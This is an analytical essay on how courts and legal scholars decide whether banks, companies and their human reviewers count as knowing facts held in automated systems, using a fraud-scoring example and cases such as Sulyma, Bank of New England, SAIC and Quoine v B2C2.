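# Whether human reviewers of AI actions are treated as knowing what the system knew

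## What it means for a system, a person or an organisation to know something

Many organisations let software make or propose decisions and assign people to approve, reject or check the results. These reviewers usually see only a small part of the information the software holds. When a decision causes harm, a court or regulator may have to decide whether the reviewer, the organisation or both knew a fact that was already in the system. The answer depends on what counts as knowledge under the applicable rule and whose knowledge matters, though under some rules knowledge is irrelevant.

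Suppose a bank's fraud-detection system gives an outgoing transfer a risk score of 91 out of 100. The score appears on a second screen, which the reviewer has to click to open. She approves the transfer from the first screen, where nothing looks odd. A colleague at the next desk keeps the bank's list of suspect accounts and could have checked the payee in a minute, but she does not ask him. The money goes to a fraudster, and the customer wants it back.

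When people say afterwards that "the system knew", they can mean four different things. They can mean that a database held a relevant fact, here the opening date of the payee's two-day-old account. They can mean that the system had computed something from stored facts, here the score of 91. They can mean that it had raised an alert, an automated mark that an item may need human attention, or that the alert was on a screen in front of a person. Any of these can happen without the next. For example, many systems score every transfer but raise alerts only for those above a threshold, so a score of 91 produces no alert if the threshold is 95. Even an alert on a screen may go unread. The score is also only an estimate. If three in ten transfers that score above 90 turn out to be fraudulent, a reviewer who reads "91" learns that there is a serious risk of fraud, but not that this transfer is fraudulent.

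### What counts as a person knowing

A person has actual knowledge of something when she is in fact aware of it. The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Intel Corporation Investment Policy Committee v. Sulyma* (2020) depended on that definition. Christopher Sulyma, who worked at Intel from 2010 to 2012, sued the administrators of his retirement plans in October 2015, alleging that they had invested too much in hedge funds, private equity and similar assets. The federal statute on retirement plans gave him six years to sue, but only three from the date he gained "actual knowledge" of the alleged breach. The administrators had emailed him directions to a website where notices broke the investments down by percentage, and they had records of his repeated visits to the site. He testified that he did not remember reviewing the notices.

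A unanimous Court held that people do not necessarily know what is in a disclosure they received but did not read. For the bank, this means that a record of the reviewer opening the second screen would be evidence that she knew the score, but not conclusive proof. The Court still allowed knowledge to be proved in the usual ways, including by testimony under oath and inference from circumstances. The decision interprets one phrase in one statute, and it concerned the knowledge of the claimant, not of someone accused of wrongdoing. But the Court relied on the ordinary dictionary meaning of the words, so its reasoning should carry some weight wherever a statute uses them.

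Constructive knowledge is a looser standard, under which the law treats a person as knowing what a reasonable inquiry would have shown. Sulyma would probably have lost under it, because he could have reached the information in a few clicks. The reviewer may well have constructive knowledge of the score for the same reason.

How far that goes depends on what the reviewer had already seen. DeMott (2003), the lead drafter of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law on people who act for others, explains the distinction in *When Is a Principal Charged with an Agent's Knowledge?* with the example of an estate agent selling a house. The agent notices small piles of sawdust around the foundations, understands that sawdust suggests termites, and checks no further because she does not want to delay the sale. She has "reason to know" of the termites because she can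 infer them from facts she already has. An agent who never visits the house has no such facts, so she "should know" only if she had a duty to inspect. A warning icon beside the payee's name would give the reviewer reason to know of a problem, as the sawdust did for the estate agent. Without an icon, the reviewer should have known only if opening the second screen was part of her job.

Wilful blindness means suspecting a fact and deliberately avoiding confirmation of it. Under the American test, which the Supreme Court set out in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a person must believe there is a high probability that the fact exists and must take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it (syllabus, FindLaw). A reviewer meets both requirements if she is nearly sure that a transfer is fraudulent and switches off her second monitor to avoid confirming it before she approves the transfer. If she never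 opens the screen, it is unclear whether that omission is a "deliberate action". English marine insurance law is less demanding on this point. Its doctrine of "blind-eye knowledge", as DeMott describes it, covers a shipowner who suspects that his ship is unseaworthy and consciously refrains from asking.

Recklessness requires less than either version. A reckless person is aware of a substantial and unjustified risk and goes ahead anyway. For example, a reviewer might know that three in ten of the transfers in her queue are frauds and approve them all unread so that she can leave on time. A charge of wilful blindness would probably fail, because she has no belief about any particular transfer and a three-in-ten chance is hardly a "high probability", but a charge of recklessness might succeed. The reviewer in the original example suspected nothing, and so is neither reckless nor wilfully blind.

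The boundaries between these categories are blurred, and courts draw them differently. In *Baden v Société Générale*, which DeMott quotes, an English court listed five grades of knowledge, from actual knowledge down to knowledge of circumstances that would put an honest and reasonable person on inquiry.

### Imputation runs upward

A company has no mind of its own, so in law its knowledge mostly comes from the people who work for it. Imputation is the rule that counts one person's knowledge as another's. It is part of agency law, which governs people (agents) who act on behalf of and under the control of someone else (the principal). The bank is a principal and the reviewer is one of its agents.

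Section 5.03 of the Restatement imputes to the principal any fact that the agent knows or has reason to know, if the fact is "material to the agent's duties to the principal". ALI's *11th Circuit Court of Appeals Cites Restatement 3rd of Agency* (2018) reports a case in which homeowners hired roofers, who ordered and opened packs of shingles with the manufacturer's terms, including an arbitration clause, printed on the wrapper. The court held that the roofers' notice of the terms was also the homeowners' notice, so the homeowners could not plead ignorance. The passage relies on the roofers having opened the packs and does not mention whether they read the terms. The result differs from *Sulyma* because the two courts applied different standards. Reason to know satisfies section 5.03, while the retirement statute in *Sulyma* required actual awareness.

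If the reviewer had opened the second screen and read the 91, the bank would also have known the score, whether or not she told anyone. She never opened it, so she has no knowledge of the score to attribute to the bank. The Restatement does not impute facts that an agent merely should have known. Trans-Lex's *Attribution of knowledge to principal* (2020), part of an online collection of principles of international commercial law, is broader and attributes to the principal whatever the agent "ought to have known". Under that wording, the bank might be treated as knowing the score even though she never read it.

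DeMott uses incentives to explain why the law imputes an agent's knowledge to the principal even when the agent stays silent. The principal chooses the agents, pays them and tells them how to handle information, and can therefore make silence attractive without asking for it. A bank that pays its reviewers by the number of transfers cleared does something similar. If agents could keep bad news from their principals with no legal effect, principals would have good reason to encourage it. DeMott finds the two traditional explanations incomplete. Oliver Wendell Holmes thought that the law treats principal and agent as a single person, but that does not explain why some of an agent's knowledge is not imputed to the principal. Joseph Story thought that the law presumes the agent did her duty and passed the information on, but courts impute the knowledge even when the principal can prove that the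 agent kept quiet, and even when the agent was following the principal's instructions.

Courts generally do not impute to a principal the knowledge of an agent who has turned wholly against it, for instance by taking a bribe from the other side to keep quiet, though they may still do so to protect an outsider who reasonably relied on the agent's authority. A principal is also not treated as knowing what its agent has forgotten. DeMott discusses an 1889 New York case in which a lawyer had once handled another client's mortgage on the same property, but the court thought he had probably forgotten it because he did an "enormous amount of business" of that sort. Reviewers who clear hundreds of items a day are in a similar position. Some courts presume that an agent remembers what she learned recently, and DeMott prefers that approach because forgetting is convenient once the knowledge has become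 a liability.

The rule does not work in reverse, so an agent is not taken to know what only her principal knows. The syllabus of the Supreme Court of Oklahoma's *Kotzman v. Condit* (1934) includes this point as a heading. DeMott gives the analogy of a basketball team, which scores whenever one of its players does, although no particular player scores whenever the team does. If the bank's managers know that a gang is targeting new accounts and tell nobody, the reviewer is not taken to know it. Nor is she taken to know what her colleague knows about the suspect list, because his knowledge is attributed to the bank and could reach her only if the bank's knowledge were then attributed to her.

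DeMott notes an exception in American debt-collection law, where some courts have treated a collection agency as knowing that a debtor had a lawyer because the creditor knew and did not tell the agency. She adds that a principal who withholds information from an agent so that the agent will innocently mislead a customer is liable for using the agent as a tool, and that this liability does not require imputation.

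### Why software is not an agent in this sense

The fraud system is not the bank's agent, so the bank does not know the score by imputation as soon as the system computes it. Petrin (2026), in *AI Accountability from the Outside In*, explains that under existing law only humans and legal entities such as companies can be agents. A computer program is an "instrumentality", something through which a person acts. Section 5.03 therefore imputes no knowledge of the score to the bank until a human reads it or has reason to know of it.

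This leaves a possible gap where a rule requires knowledge and no person had any. Petrin accepts that the gap exists but expects it to be rare, because harm from AI can usually be traced to a failure in design, testing, deployment or supervision. In the cases he surveys, courts look at what the organisation did, not whether the software's action was wrongful in itself. For example, when a chatbot on Air Canada's website gave a customer incorrect information, a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible.

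Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, would make that approach general. They use the word "agent" as an analogy and say that AI programs are not the responsible actors. They propose holding the people and organisations behind a program to objective standards, which measure conduct against what a reasonable person would have done, whatever the defendant actually thought. They argue that nobody should get a lighter duty of care by replacing a human agent with software. Where the law would require knowledge or recklessness from a human actor, they would ask whether those who designed, maintained and implemented the program acted reasonably.

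Their argument rests on the view that the best reasons for considering a defendant's actual state of mind are to protect human liberty and to avoid frightening people out of innocent conduct. A program has no liberty to protect and cannot be frightened. This is persuasive for the program, but it is a weaker reason to lower the standard for a reviewer, who has liberty to protect and can be frightened. The argument is also harder to apply where a legislature has written "actual knowledge" into a statute. In *Sulyma* the U.S. Supreme Court conceded that its reading might weaken the protection the statute gave to plan administrators, but said that any change was up to Congress.

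### What two reviewers know between them

A group has what logicians call distributed knowledge of a fact if its members could work the fact out by pooling what each of them knows. Suppose a reviewer, Ana, can see that a transfer is going to account 4471 but doesn't know that the account belongs to a fraud ring. Ben, her colleague at the next desk, knows who the account belongs to but can't see the transfer. Together they could work out that the money is going to the ring, so they have distributed knowledge of that fact although neither of them knows it.

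Common knowledge is far more demanding. If $Ep$ means "everyone in the group knows $p$", then $p$ is common knowledge when $Ep$ is true, and $EEp$ (everyone knows that everyone knows it), and $EEEp$, and so on without end. Suppose that Ana and Ben each see the transfer and separately read the warning about account 4471. $Ep$ is then true, but neither can tell whether the other has read the warning. Each may assume that the other is dealing with it, and the transfer goes through. If a supervisor had read the warning aloud to them together, each would have known that the other knew, and neither could have been mistaken about that.

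The law treats the two situations very differently. When Ana and Ben have both read the warning, each has actual knowledge, and uncertainty about the other may explain their inaction without excusing it. When each holds half of the story, neither has actual knowledge of the fraud, and imputation attributes two separate facts to the bank. American and German courts have each developed their own answer to whether a court may combine those facts and treat the bank as knowing what they show together. Software complicates this question because a system that holds both the transfer record and the suspect list can combine them instantly. The result is computed knowledge, in the loose sense in which "the system knew", but no human is aware of it.

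### Liability for not looking

Knowledge matters less if the customer sues for negligence. She has to show that the defendant owed her a duty of reasonable care and failed to meet it, and that the failure caused her loss, but she does not have to show what the defendant knew. Ayres and Balkin write that people must meet the standard of reasonable care "regardless of their actual knowledge and intentions". The same applies when a principal relies on an agent. In DeMott's example, an estate agent never visits a house that has termites. If the seller owed the buyer a duty to inspect and left the job to the agent, the seller is liable for the agent's failure to do it, even though nobody knew about the termites and there was no knowledge to impute to the seller.

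The bank is in the seller's position if it owed the customer a duty to check risky transfers. Whether it did depends on the country and the contract. The reviewer may owe a duty to her employer even if she owes none to the customer. In *Lister v Romford Ice* the House of Lords held a lorry driver liable to his employer for the damage his carelessness had caused. DeMott observes that principals seldom bring such claims, partly because of their effect on morale.

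Proof that the reviewer never opened the second screen is therefore a good defence to a claim that requires actual knowledge, but it is evidence against her if the complaint is that she did not look. The customer must still show that looking would have made a difference, and if seven in ten transfers with such scores are genuine, the bank may argue that a careful reviewer would have let this one through. The fault may also be the bank's rather than hers. If the bank told reviewers to work from the first screen and allowed them forty seconds for each transfer, she did what a careful employee in her place would have done, and the bank was careless to put the score where she had neither the time nor any reason to look.

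## Bank of New England and the German file rule: adding up what an organisation holds

Imputation treats Ana and Ben's bank as knowing two separate facts, hers about the transfer and his about the account. A court has to combine them to find that the bank knew it was paying the fraud ring, and lawyers call the result collective knowledge. The First Circuit, a federal appeals court, accepted this approach in an influential American decision, *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), which upheld a bank's criminal conviction for failing to report cash withdrawals.

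### Thirty-one cash withdrawals

American law required banks to report any cash transaction above 10,000 dollars within fifteen days. Wilful failure to report was a felony if it was part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than 100,000 dollars in twelve months. On thirty-one occasions between May 1983 and July 1984, James McDonough, a regular customer at a Bank of New England branch, handed a teller two to four cheques at once, each for less than 10,000 dollars, and received a single sum of more than 10,000 dollars in cash. The bank's settlement sheets listed each cheque as a separate item. The bank filed no reports on these withdrawals until May 1985, shortly after it received a grand jury subpoena.

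The court readily decided that the bank should have reported the withdrawals. The regulations defined a transaction by the physical transfer of cash, and each visit ended in one transfer, however many cheques McDonough had used. Wilfulness was a harder question because the prosecution had to prove that the bank knew about the reporting requirement and specifically intended to violate it.

The trial judge told the jury that the bank knew of the requirement if any one employee, acting within the scope of the job, knew that a withdrawal by several cheques had to be reported. The bank also knew, the judge said, if several employees each knew part of the requirement and the parts added up to the whole. The judge gave the example of employees A, B and C, who each know one facet of the rule, so the bank "knows them all".

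The judge allowed the jury to add up employees' knowledge of a legal requirement. Nobody had to combine facts about McDonough, because on each occasion a single teller saw all his cheques and paid out all the cash. In Ana and Ben's case, by contrast, the missing piece is a fact about the payee. But the First Circuit gave broader reasons for approving the instruction. It said that companies divide their duties and operations into small components, and that the sum of those components is the company's knowledge of an operation. In the court's view, it does not matter whether employees handling one component know what those handling another are doing. The court also quoted an earlier decision that a company cannot plead innocence by arguing that no single employee had all the information and so understood its significance. On that reasoning, Ana and Ben's bank knew that it was paying the ring.

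The bank objected that the instruction let the jury convict it merely for having a poor internal communications network. This objection was weaker because collective knowledge was not enough for a conviction. The jury also had to find either that an employee had wilfully failed to file a report or that the bank had shown "flagrant organizational indifference" to its obligations. On indifference, the judge told jurors to consider the bank's efforts to inform its employees of the law and check their compliance, its policies, and its response to the information it received.

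There was plenty of evidence against the bank. A former teller testified that the head teller, Patricia Murphy, knew the withdrawals were reportable and had once deliberately not filed a report because McDonough was "a good customer". Other employees guessed that he was a bookmaker and suspected that he was splitting his withdrawals to avoid the reports. All branch managers and head tellers had received instructions in a May 1983 memo to report multiple transactions totalling more than 10,000 dollars in a day, and an auditor had discussed the duty with Murphy and another head teller. On 7 August 1984 law enforcement officers told the bank directly that McDonough's withdrawals were reportable. The bank still had time to report the last one, made only a week earlier, but did not.

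The prosecution may not have needed collective knowledge, since this evidence suggests that Murphy knew of both the rule and the withdrawals. Yet the jury acquitted Murphy, the other head teller and McDonough, and convicted only the bank. The verdict does not show whether the jurors added up fragments of knowledge, relied on what some other employee knew, or based their decision on indifference. The case is therefore good authority that a court may add up what employees know, but weak evidence that doing so changes the outcome. Against a bank that relies on software and hurried reviewers, the decision's reasoning on indifference may be more useful, because a prosecutor can prove indifference from training records, staffing and ignored warnings without reconstructing what each reviewer knew.

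### Why another court refused to add knowledge up

The D.C. Circuit rejected the same technique under a different statute in *USA v. Science Applications Intl* (2010). Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC) had contracted to advise the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission on possible rules for recycling and releasing radioactively contaminated materials. It promised to avoid work that might create a conflict of interest and to disclose any conflict it discovered. During the contracts it also worked for two companies on a clean-up project in Tennessee that involved recycling such materials. One of its vice-presidents worked on the Commission's contract while sitting on the board of a trade association that campaigned for national recycling standards.

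The government sued under the False Claims Act, which penalises anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for public money. It argued that each invoice falsely implied that SAIC was keeping its promises about conflicts. The jury found sixty false claims and seventeen false statements. The trial judge tripled the damages and added penalties, so SAIC owed about 6.5 million dollars. The jury awarded 78 dollars for the breach of contract, so almost all of the money depended on whether SAIC had acted "knowingly".

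The judge had told the jurors to treat the knowledge of all employees and agents as if it were "added together and combined into one collective pool of information". They could find that SAIC had acted knowingly if the pool gave a reasonably complete picture of the false claims. The D.C. Circuit held that the instruction was wrong, set aside the judgment on the false claims and ordered a new trial.

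The court started from the statute, which defines "knowingly" as actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard of the truth. Congress adopted that definition in 1986 to catch "ostrich-like conduct" by executives who shield themselves from what their subordinates are doing. It did not intend to punish honest mistakes or ordinary negligence. The court thought collective knowledge would remove this limit, because a plaintiff could combine innocent pieces of information held by people who had never been in contact with each other. Under the judge's instruction, SAIC could be liable even if no individual knew, or was reckless in not knowing, about both the Commission's contract and the conflicting work. It could also be liable even if it had taken reasonable steps to look for conflicts. The instruction treated the knowledge of potentially thousands of ordinary employees the same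 as that of corporate officers.

The government relied mainly on the First Circuit's decision. The D.C. Circuit considered it easy to distinguish, saying that proof of intent in the bank's case had depended on the wrongful intent of specific employees. That is a generous reading, because the jury could also find wilfulness from the bank's indifference as an institution. The court's other point is more convincing. The First Circuit thought it necessary to add up employees' knowledge because companies could otherwise escape liability by dividing it. Under the False Claims Act, a plaintiff can instead prove knowledge by showing that the company's structure kept it from learning the truth and that this amounted to deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard.

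Under a statute like the False Claims Act, a plaintiff could not win against Ana and Ben's bank just by adding her fact to his. The plaintiff would have to find out why the suspect list was on one desk and the transfers were on another. If the managers had kept them apart because matching them slowed down payments, that would look like deliberate ignorance. If it had never occurred to anyone to connect them, the bank was probably only careless, which is not enough for liability.

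Even where courts accept collective knowledge, they add together only what employees know. That excludes the unread score of 91 and any unread match that software found overnight between a transfer and the suspect list.

### The German duty to store and to ask

In deciding what a company knows, German civil courts have moved some way from what its employees know towards what its records hold. *Digitale Wissensorganisation* (Linke 2021), a doctoral thesis on corporate knowledge and autonomous systems, describes the change. Section 166 of the German Civil Code imputes an agent's knowledge to the principal, but only if the agent took part in the transaction. In a large company, the employee who has the relevant knowledge is often not the one who took part. Courts at first dealt with this case by case. In two parallel cases reported in 1989, the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil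 court, treated a bank that made a contract at one branch as knowing what an employee at another branch knew, because the branches could easily have exchanged the information.

One panel of the court then developed a general rule in four judgments between 1989 and 2000. In the first, it argued that a person who deals with an organisation should be no worse off than one who deals with an individual, who cannot split a fact between departments. It also pointed out that organisations typically keep certain kinds of information in files. In its judgment of 2 February 1996 (V ZR 239/94), the panel turned these arguments into a duty to organise communication properly. An organisation must make sure that employees pass on information when they can see that it matters to colleagues, and that they ask for information when they can see that a colleague or a file probably has it. If it fails to do so,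 the court treats it as knowing that information.

In the same judgment, the court limited the rule so that it would not burden companies with more than any human being could manage. The person who acted must have had both a real opportunity and an occasion to get the information from memory, storage or other people. Whether the company should have stored a fact depends on how likely it seemed at the time that the fact would become legally relevant. How long it should have kept the fact depends on the fact's recognisable importance, and a company gains nothing by deleting it too early. Whether somebody should have looked the fact up depends on how important the occasion was and how difficult the search would have been.

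Strictly speaking, nobody can enforce this duty. Linke explains that a company does not owe damages merely for neglecting it. The company loses only the ability to plead ignorance under a rule that makes knowledge relevant, such as one that starts a limitation period, and it loses this even if it was not at fault. These consequences are milder than a felony conviction or triple damages, which probably helps to explain why German judges can be less cautious than the D.C. Circuit.

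Both courts wanted companies and individuals to be on an equal footing. The D.C. Circuit worried that jurors would apply a lower standard of knowledge to companies, while the German judges worried that large organisations would have an advantage over individuals. An individual who had both Ana's fact and Ben's would usually connect them, so treating the bank as knowing the result seems fair if the bank ought to have brought the two together. If it had no reason to, treating it as knowing would leave it worse off than an individual, who never has to search the memories of thousands of people. The German limits are meant to separate these two cases.

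Suppose the bank is German and a civil rule makes its knowledge relevant. Ben's entry about account 4471 was clearly worth storing, since the only purpose of the list is to stop payments to suspects. There was probably an occasion to consult the list if the transfer was a large payment to a two-day-old account, but probably not if it was a tenant's monthly rent. If there was an occasion, the bank counts as knowing whose account it was. Ana does not, because the court held in October 2000 that knowledge is attributed to the company and not to the individual who acted for it.

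Linke argues that under the German file rule, the court still attributes to a company something that a human employee knew at some point, and the files only help to justify doing so. He therefore rejects the reading that a company knows whatever is in its files. He points out that if an employee learns a fact and fails to record it when they should have, the company still counts as knowing it. On his reading, the rule does not cover information that software collected and no human ever read. However, courts in Hamm, Saarbrücken and Frankfurt have attributed information to the operator of a system that obtained and processed it fully automatically.

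German scholars disagree about how to extend the rule to AI. Linke reports that Spindler and Seidel expect there will soon be hardly any information that is too much trouble to store or find, because digital storage and search keep getting easier. But they refuse to redefine knowledge as the availability of information. Hacker distinguishes explicit knowledge, which a human can see in a system's output, from implicit knowledge, the reasons for that output, which exist only as connections inside a neural network. He would look to the human who can see the output for explicit knowledge and to the system itself for implicit knowledge. In the bank's case, the 91 is explicit, and whatever pattern led the model to produce it is implicit.

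Linke starts from the hypothesis that the existing rules fit less well the more autonomous a system is. Where information gets lost between the system and the human, he would attribute it directly from the system to the company, without making the system a legal person. Unlike Hacker, he rejects attributing implicit knowledge when a system helps people reach decisions. A practical argument for this limit is that no employee could have read the pattern out of the network, however well the bank organised its files.

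### Software as part of the company's mind

Diamantis proposes a more radical change in *The Extended Corporate Mind*, arguing that the law must sometimes treat companies as if they "know" the information on their servers and "intend" the decisions their automated systems make. He worries that because the law has always defined corporate misconduct in terms of employee misconduct, a company can shed liability by transferring work from employees to algorithms. His solution draws on Clark and Chalmers's extended mind thesis, a theory in the philosophy of mind which holds that a mind includes any outside system that sufficiently assists thought. Diamantis reasons that if a card index can be part of a person's memory, a company's algorithms can be part of its mind.

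This is an argument for changing the law. Diamantis would keep the search for a mental state, which Ayres and Balkin would drop, and extend it to more places. His approach has an advantage when a statute uses the word "know" and a court cannot ignore it, although the court would still have to accept that a server can meet that requirement.

The difficulty is that the thesis requires the system to assist thought. A card index is plausibly part of its owner's memory because she relies on it, but a server full of logs doesn't assist anyone if nobody consults them. If the bank's software automatically blocks transfers above a certain score, the score affects the bank's decisions even if nobody reads it. But if the score just sits unread on a second screen, the thesis gives little reason to say that the bank knew it. A bank that ignored its fraud software would then know less than a bank that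 used it, which is the wrong incentive. To avoid that result, the thesis would need something like the German duty to consult.

Brady writes in *Beyond Respondeat Superior* that courts already construct a company's knowledge by aggregating what its employees know, and that a similar logic could cover AI systems that are integral to the company's decisions. Her argument depends on courts accepting this aggregation, which the D.C. Circuit has rejected for the False Claims Act.

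### Perrier's score

Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, tries to measure how far a company's mind extends. His idea is that a company knows a fact to the extent that it can retrieve the fact cheaply and reliably. He calls a procedure for establishing a fact a pipeline. A typical pipeline searches the company's records, has a language model summarise what it finds and then verifies the answer. Retrieval fails when the search misses the right record, generation fails when the model misstates it, and verification fails when the check gives the wrong verdict. If $\varepsilon_{ret}$, $\varepsilon_{gen}$ and $\varepsilon_{ver}$ are the error rates of these steps, and the errors are independent of each other, the total error is

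$$\varepsilon_{tot} = 1 - (1-\varepsilon_{ret})(1-\varepsilon_{gen})(1-\varepsilon_{ver}).$$

The pipeline's score combines this error with the cost of running it:

$$s = \left(1 + \frac{E[T]}{\tau^*}\right)^{-1} \times (1 - \varepsilon_{tot}).$$

$E[T]$ is the expected time the pipeline takes, and $\tau^*$ is a reference time that determines what counts as slow. A pipeline whose expected time equals $\tau^*$ has its score halved. The company's score for a fact is the highest score of any of its pipelines, and the company counts as knowing the fact if that score reaches a chosen threshold.

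Suppose the bank can search its records to find out who is behind account 4471. The error rates are 5% for retrieval, 10% for generation and 2% for verification, so the probability that all three steps go right is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.98, or about 0.84. The search takes one minute and the reference time is ten minutes, which gives a time factor of 1/1.1, or about 0.91. Multiplying the two gives a score of about 0.76. The bank therefore knows who is behind the account if the threshold is 0.7, but not if it is 0.8.

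Under Perrier's proposal, a company has actual knowledge if it ran the pipeline and a cautious estimate of the score passes a high threshold. It has constructive knowledge if a good enough pipeline was available and nobody ran it. Deliberately suppressing a cheap and reliable test could be evidence of wilful blindness. The proposal is attractive because it would let a court check a company's claim that it could not have known. Query logs and tested error rates would show how long a search takes and how often it is right, which would also help a German court judge how difficult a search would have been.

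Assuming that errors are independent can affect whether the bank passes. Perrier acknowledges that errors may be correlated, and recommends using a measured joint error or a suitable bound when they are. The total error is the probability that at least one step goes wrong. If no two steps ever go wrong in the same case, it is 5% + 10% + 2%, or 17%, and the score is about 0.75. If the errors overlap as much as possible, it is 10%, and the score is about 0.82. The bank passes a threshold of 0.7 either way, but whether it passes 0.8 depends on how the errors are correlated, which it may never have measured.

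Correcting for the correlation can even make the score misleading. Errors might overlap because the same language model writes and checks the answer, and so misses its own mistakes. With the maximum overlap, the answer is wrong in 10% of cases and the check misses the mistake in 2% of all cases. With independent errors, the answer is wrong in 14.5% of cases, but the check misses only one in fifty of those mistakes, or about 0.3% of all cases. The overlapping pipeline lets through about seven times as many wrong answers and still gets the higher score, because the formula scores a caught mistake no better than a missed one. A court should care about the difference, since a company that gets no answer knows it has to keep looking, whereas a company with a wrong answer may stop.

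The threshold is arbitrary too. Perrier says that it should reflect the stakes or the relevant legal standard, and that regulatory guidance could implicitly set it. But it is not obvious whether higher stakes call for a higher or lower threshold. A higher threshold for serious harms makes it harder to show that a company knew of them, while a lower one makes companies answerable for unreliable hints. The choice of reference time is just as open. The bank's score is 0.82 with a reference time of one hour, which passes both thresholds, but 0.42 with a reference time of one minute, which fails both.

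It is also unclear which pipelines count. Perrier gives the example of a bank that detects money laundering with an old rule-based system, although it has the data and talent to build the better system its competitors use. He suggests that a regulator could argue for constructive knowledge because the bank could have built the better pipeline. But the bank never built it. The real complaint is that the bank should have invested in it, which is an allegation of negligence and does not need a theory of knowledge.

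Another example shows that the score leaves out what the search found. A manufacturer monitors its medical devices and discovers a failure rate of 0.1%, twice the permitted rate. Perrier describes this as a low score for the proposition that the device is safe. But in his formula the score depends only on time and error, so a fast and accurate monitor scores highly whether it finds the device safe or dangerous. The manufacturer knows about the defect because of the monitor's result.

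The most important omission is the German requirement of an occasion to look. Perrier confines his measure to legally relevant facts, but a fact's relevance may become clear only after the harm. If the bank can answer any question about ten million accounts in a minute, the formula implies that it knows nearly everything in its records, even though it has no reason to ask most of those questions. As search gets easier, the requirement of an occasion to look will have to be the main limit on what a company is presumed to know.

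### The score for a single reviewer

Perrier proposes his score for companies, not for individual reviewers. The calculations below extend it to a reviewer by counting only the pipelines she can run herself and replacing the ten-minute reference time with the time she has for each item.

| Who is looking | What they look for | Time needed | Reference time | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bank | Who is behind account 4471 | 1 minute | 10 minutes | 0.76 |
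| Reviewer with search access | Who is behind account 4471 | 1 minute | 40 seconds | 0.34 |
| Reviewer with search access | Who is behind account 4471 | 1 minute | 5 seconds | 0.06 |
| Reviewer without search access | Who is behind account 4471 | Not possible | Any | 0 |
| Reviewer with a second screen | The transfer's risk score | 2 seconds | 40 seconds | 0.94 |

The first three rows use the same search with the same error rates. Without search access, the reviewer has no pipeline, so her score is zero while the bank's remains 0.76. At a threshold of 0.7, the bank would know who is behind the account and she would not, which resembles the German court's distinction between the company and the person who acts for it. The last row assumes she misreads the number on the second screen one time in a hundred.

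For a reviewer with a strict time limit, even 0.34 is too high. If the search always takes a minute and the next transfer appears after forty seconds, she can never finish the search, so her score should be zero. The formula lowers the score gradually as the search gets slower, which suits a company that can decide to spend longer. For a reviewer, it would be better to use the probability that she can finish within her limit.

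The 0.94 for the second screen would support a finding that she had constructive, but not actual, knowledge of the risk score, because that figure measures only how easily she could have looked at the score.

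## Quoine v B2C2 and Captain Cook College: what the people who set up the system knew

The rules described so far depend on whether a fact about a particular decision was known to employees or recorded in files that somebody should have consulted. Courts in Singapore and Australia have instead examined what the people who designed or approved a system knew about how it would behave. In the Singapore case, two companies' programs traded with each other around midnight with no human watching. In the Australian case, staff dealt with thousands of students, but the dispute about knowledge concerned a manager who had overseen the removal of two checks on student enrolment.

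### How 309 ether sold for 3,092 bitcoin

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore and was the exchange's main market maker, which means it constantly offered to buy and sell so that customers could always find someone to trade with. B2C2, an English company, was a smaller market maker on the same exchange. The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) explains how the two companies' programs came to make thirteen trades at an absurd price on 19 April 2017.

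1. On 13 April Quoine changed the passwords for several of its systems but forgot to update the program that fetched prices from other exchanges. Without those prices, the program stopped placing Quoine's own orders to trade ether for bitcoin. Nobody received an error message because the setting for such messages was off.
2. Over the next six days traders used up most of the orders that remained.
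3. Two customers, a firm called Pulsar and a Mr Tomita, had borrowed ether from Quoine. The exchange's software calculated whether they could repay by simulating the purchase of ether at the prices currently on offer. With so few orders left, the calculation showed that they could not, and the software automatically placed orders to buy ether for them at the best available price.
4. B2C2's program normally calculated its prices from the twenty best orders on the exchange. When it had too few usable orders, it inserted a fallback price so that it could keep running. The fallback for selling ether was 10 bitcoin, while the market rate was about 0.04.
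5. B2C2's offers at 9.99999 and 10 bitcoin became the cheapest on the exchange, and the exchange's software matched them with the customers' orders.

B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for about 309 ether, worth about 12 bitcoin at the market rate. Quoine's software did not check whether the customers could pay. It sold about 3,000 bitcoin on behalf of Pulsar, a customer that had about 13.5.

B2C2's only human traders were its two founders, who monitored trades between 8 am and 6 pm Greenwich Mean Time, according to the Singapore International Commercial Court's trial judgment, *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* (2019). One of them, Maxime Boonen, had written almost all of the trading program. At 6.15 on the morning after the disputed trades, he emailed Quoine under the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". Quoine cancelled the trades that day, and B2C2 sued, relying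 on a term of the exchange that made completed orders irreversible.

### What Boonen had to know

Quoine's main defence was that its two customers had bought the ether by mistake. A party cannot normally escape a contract just because it made a mistake, since the other party may have relied on the deal in good faith. Singapore's common law allows it only if the mistake concerns a term of the contract and the other party had actual knowledge of the mistake, which includes wilful blindness. Equity, a more flexible body of rules, accepts constructive knowledge if the other party also behaved unconscionably.

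These rules are hard to apply when programs make the contract. Nobody at B2C2 knew the trades were happening, let alone that they resulted from a mistake. Low and Mik, two legal scholars whom the Singapore Court of Appeal quoted, warned that if this lack of knowledge were decisive, anyone who traded by algorithm would be immune from the defence, however egregious the other side's mistake.

Quoine asked the court to imagine the parties meeting on a trading floor just before the trades. The trial judge and four of the five appeal judges rejected this as artificial, because the parties had chosen to trade without meeting and had not reserved a right to review the results. The majority looked instead at what the programmer, Boonen, knew. B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning that it always produced the same output from the same input. It could do only what Boonen had programmed it to do,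 so the majority could trace its output back to him.

Under the majority's test, Quoine had to show that Boonen knew, or should have known, that only someone acting under a mistake would ever accept the fallback price. It also had to show that he had programmed the price to take advantage of such a mistake. It was enough for him to have had this type of mistake in mind, even if he had not foreseen the forgotten password update.

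The evidence did not show that he had. Boonen wanted the program to keep running when the market was empty, and to protect B2C2 if a trade went through then. He first set the fallback very high, then reduced it to 50 bitcoin and finally to 10. He realised that somebody's error might be one cause of a trade at that price, but he thought such trades unlikely and had not considered in detail how they might happen. The trial judge called his programming opportunistic but not sinister. The majority agreed and held that B2C2 was entitled to the proceeds.

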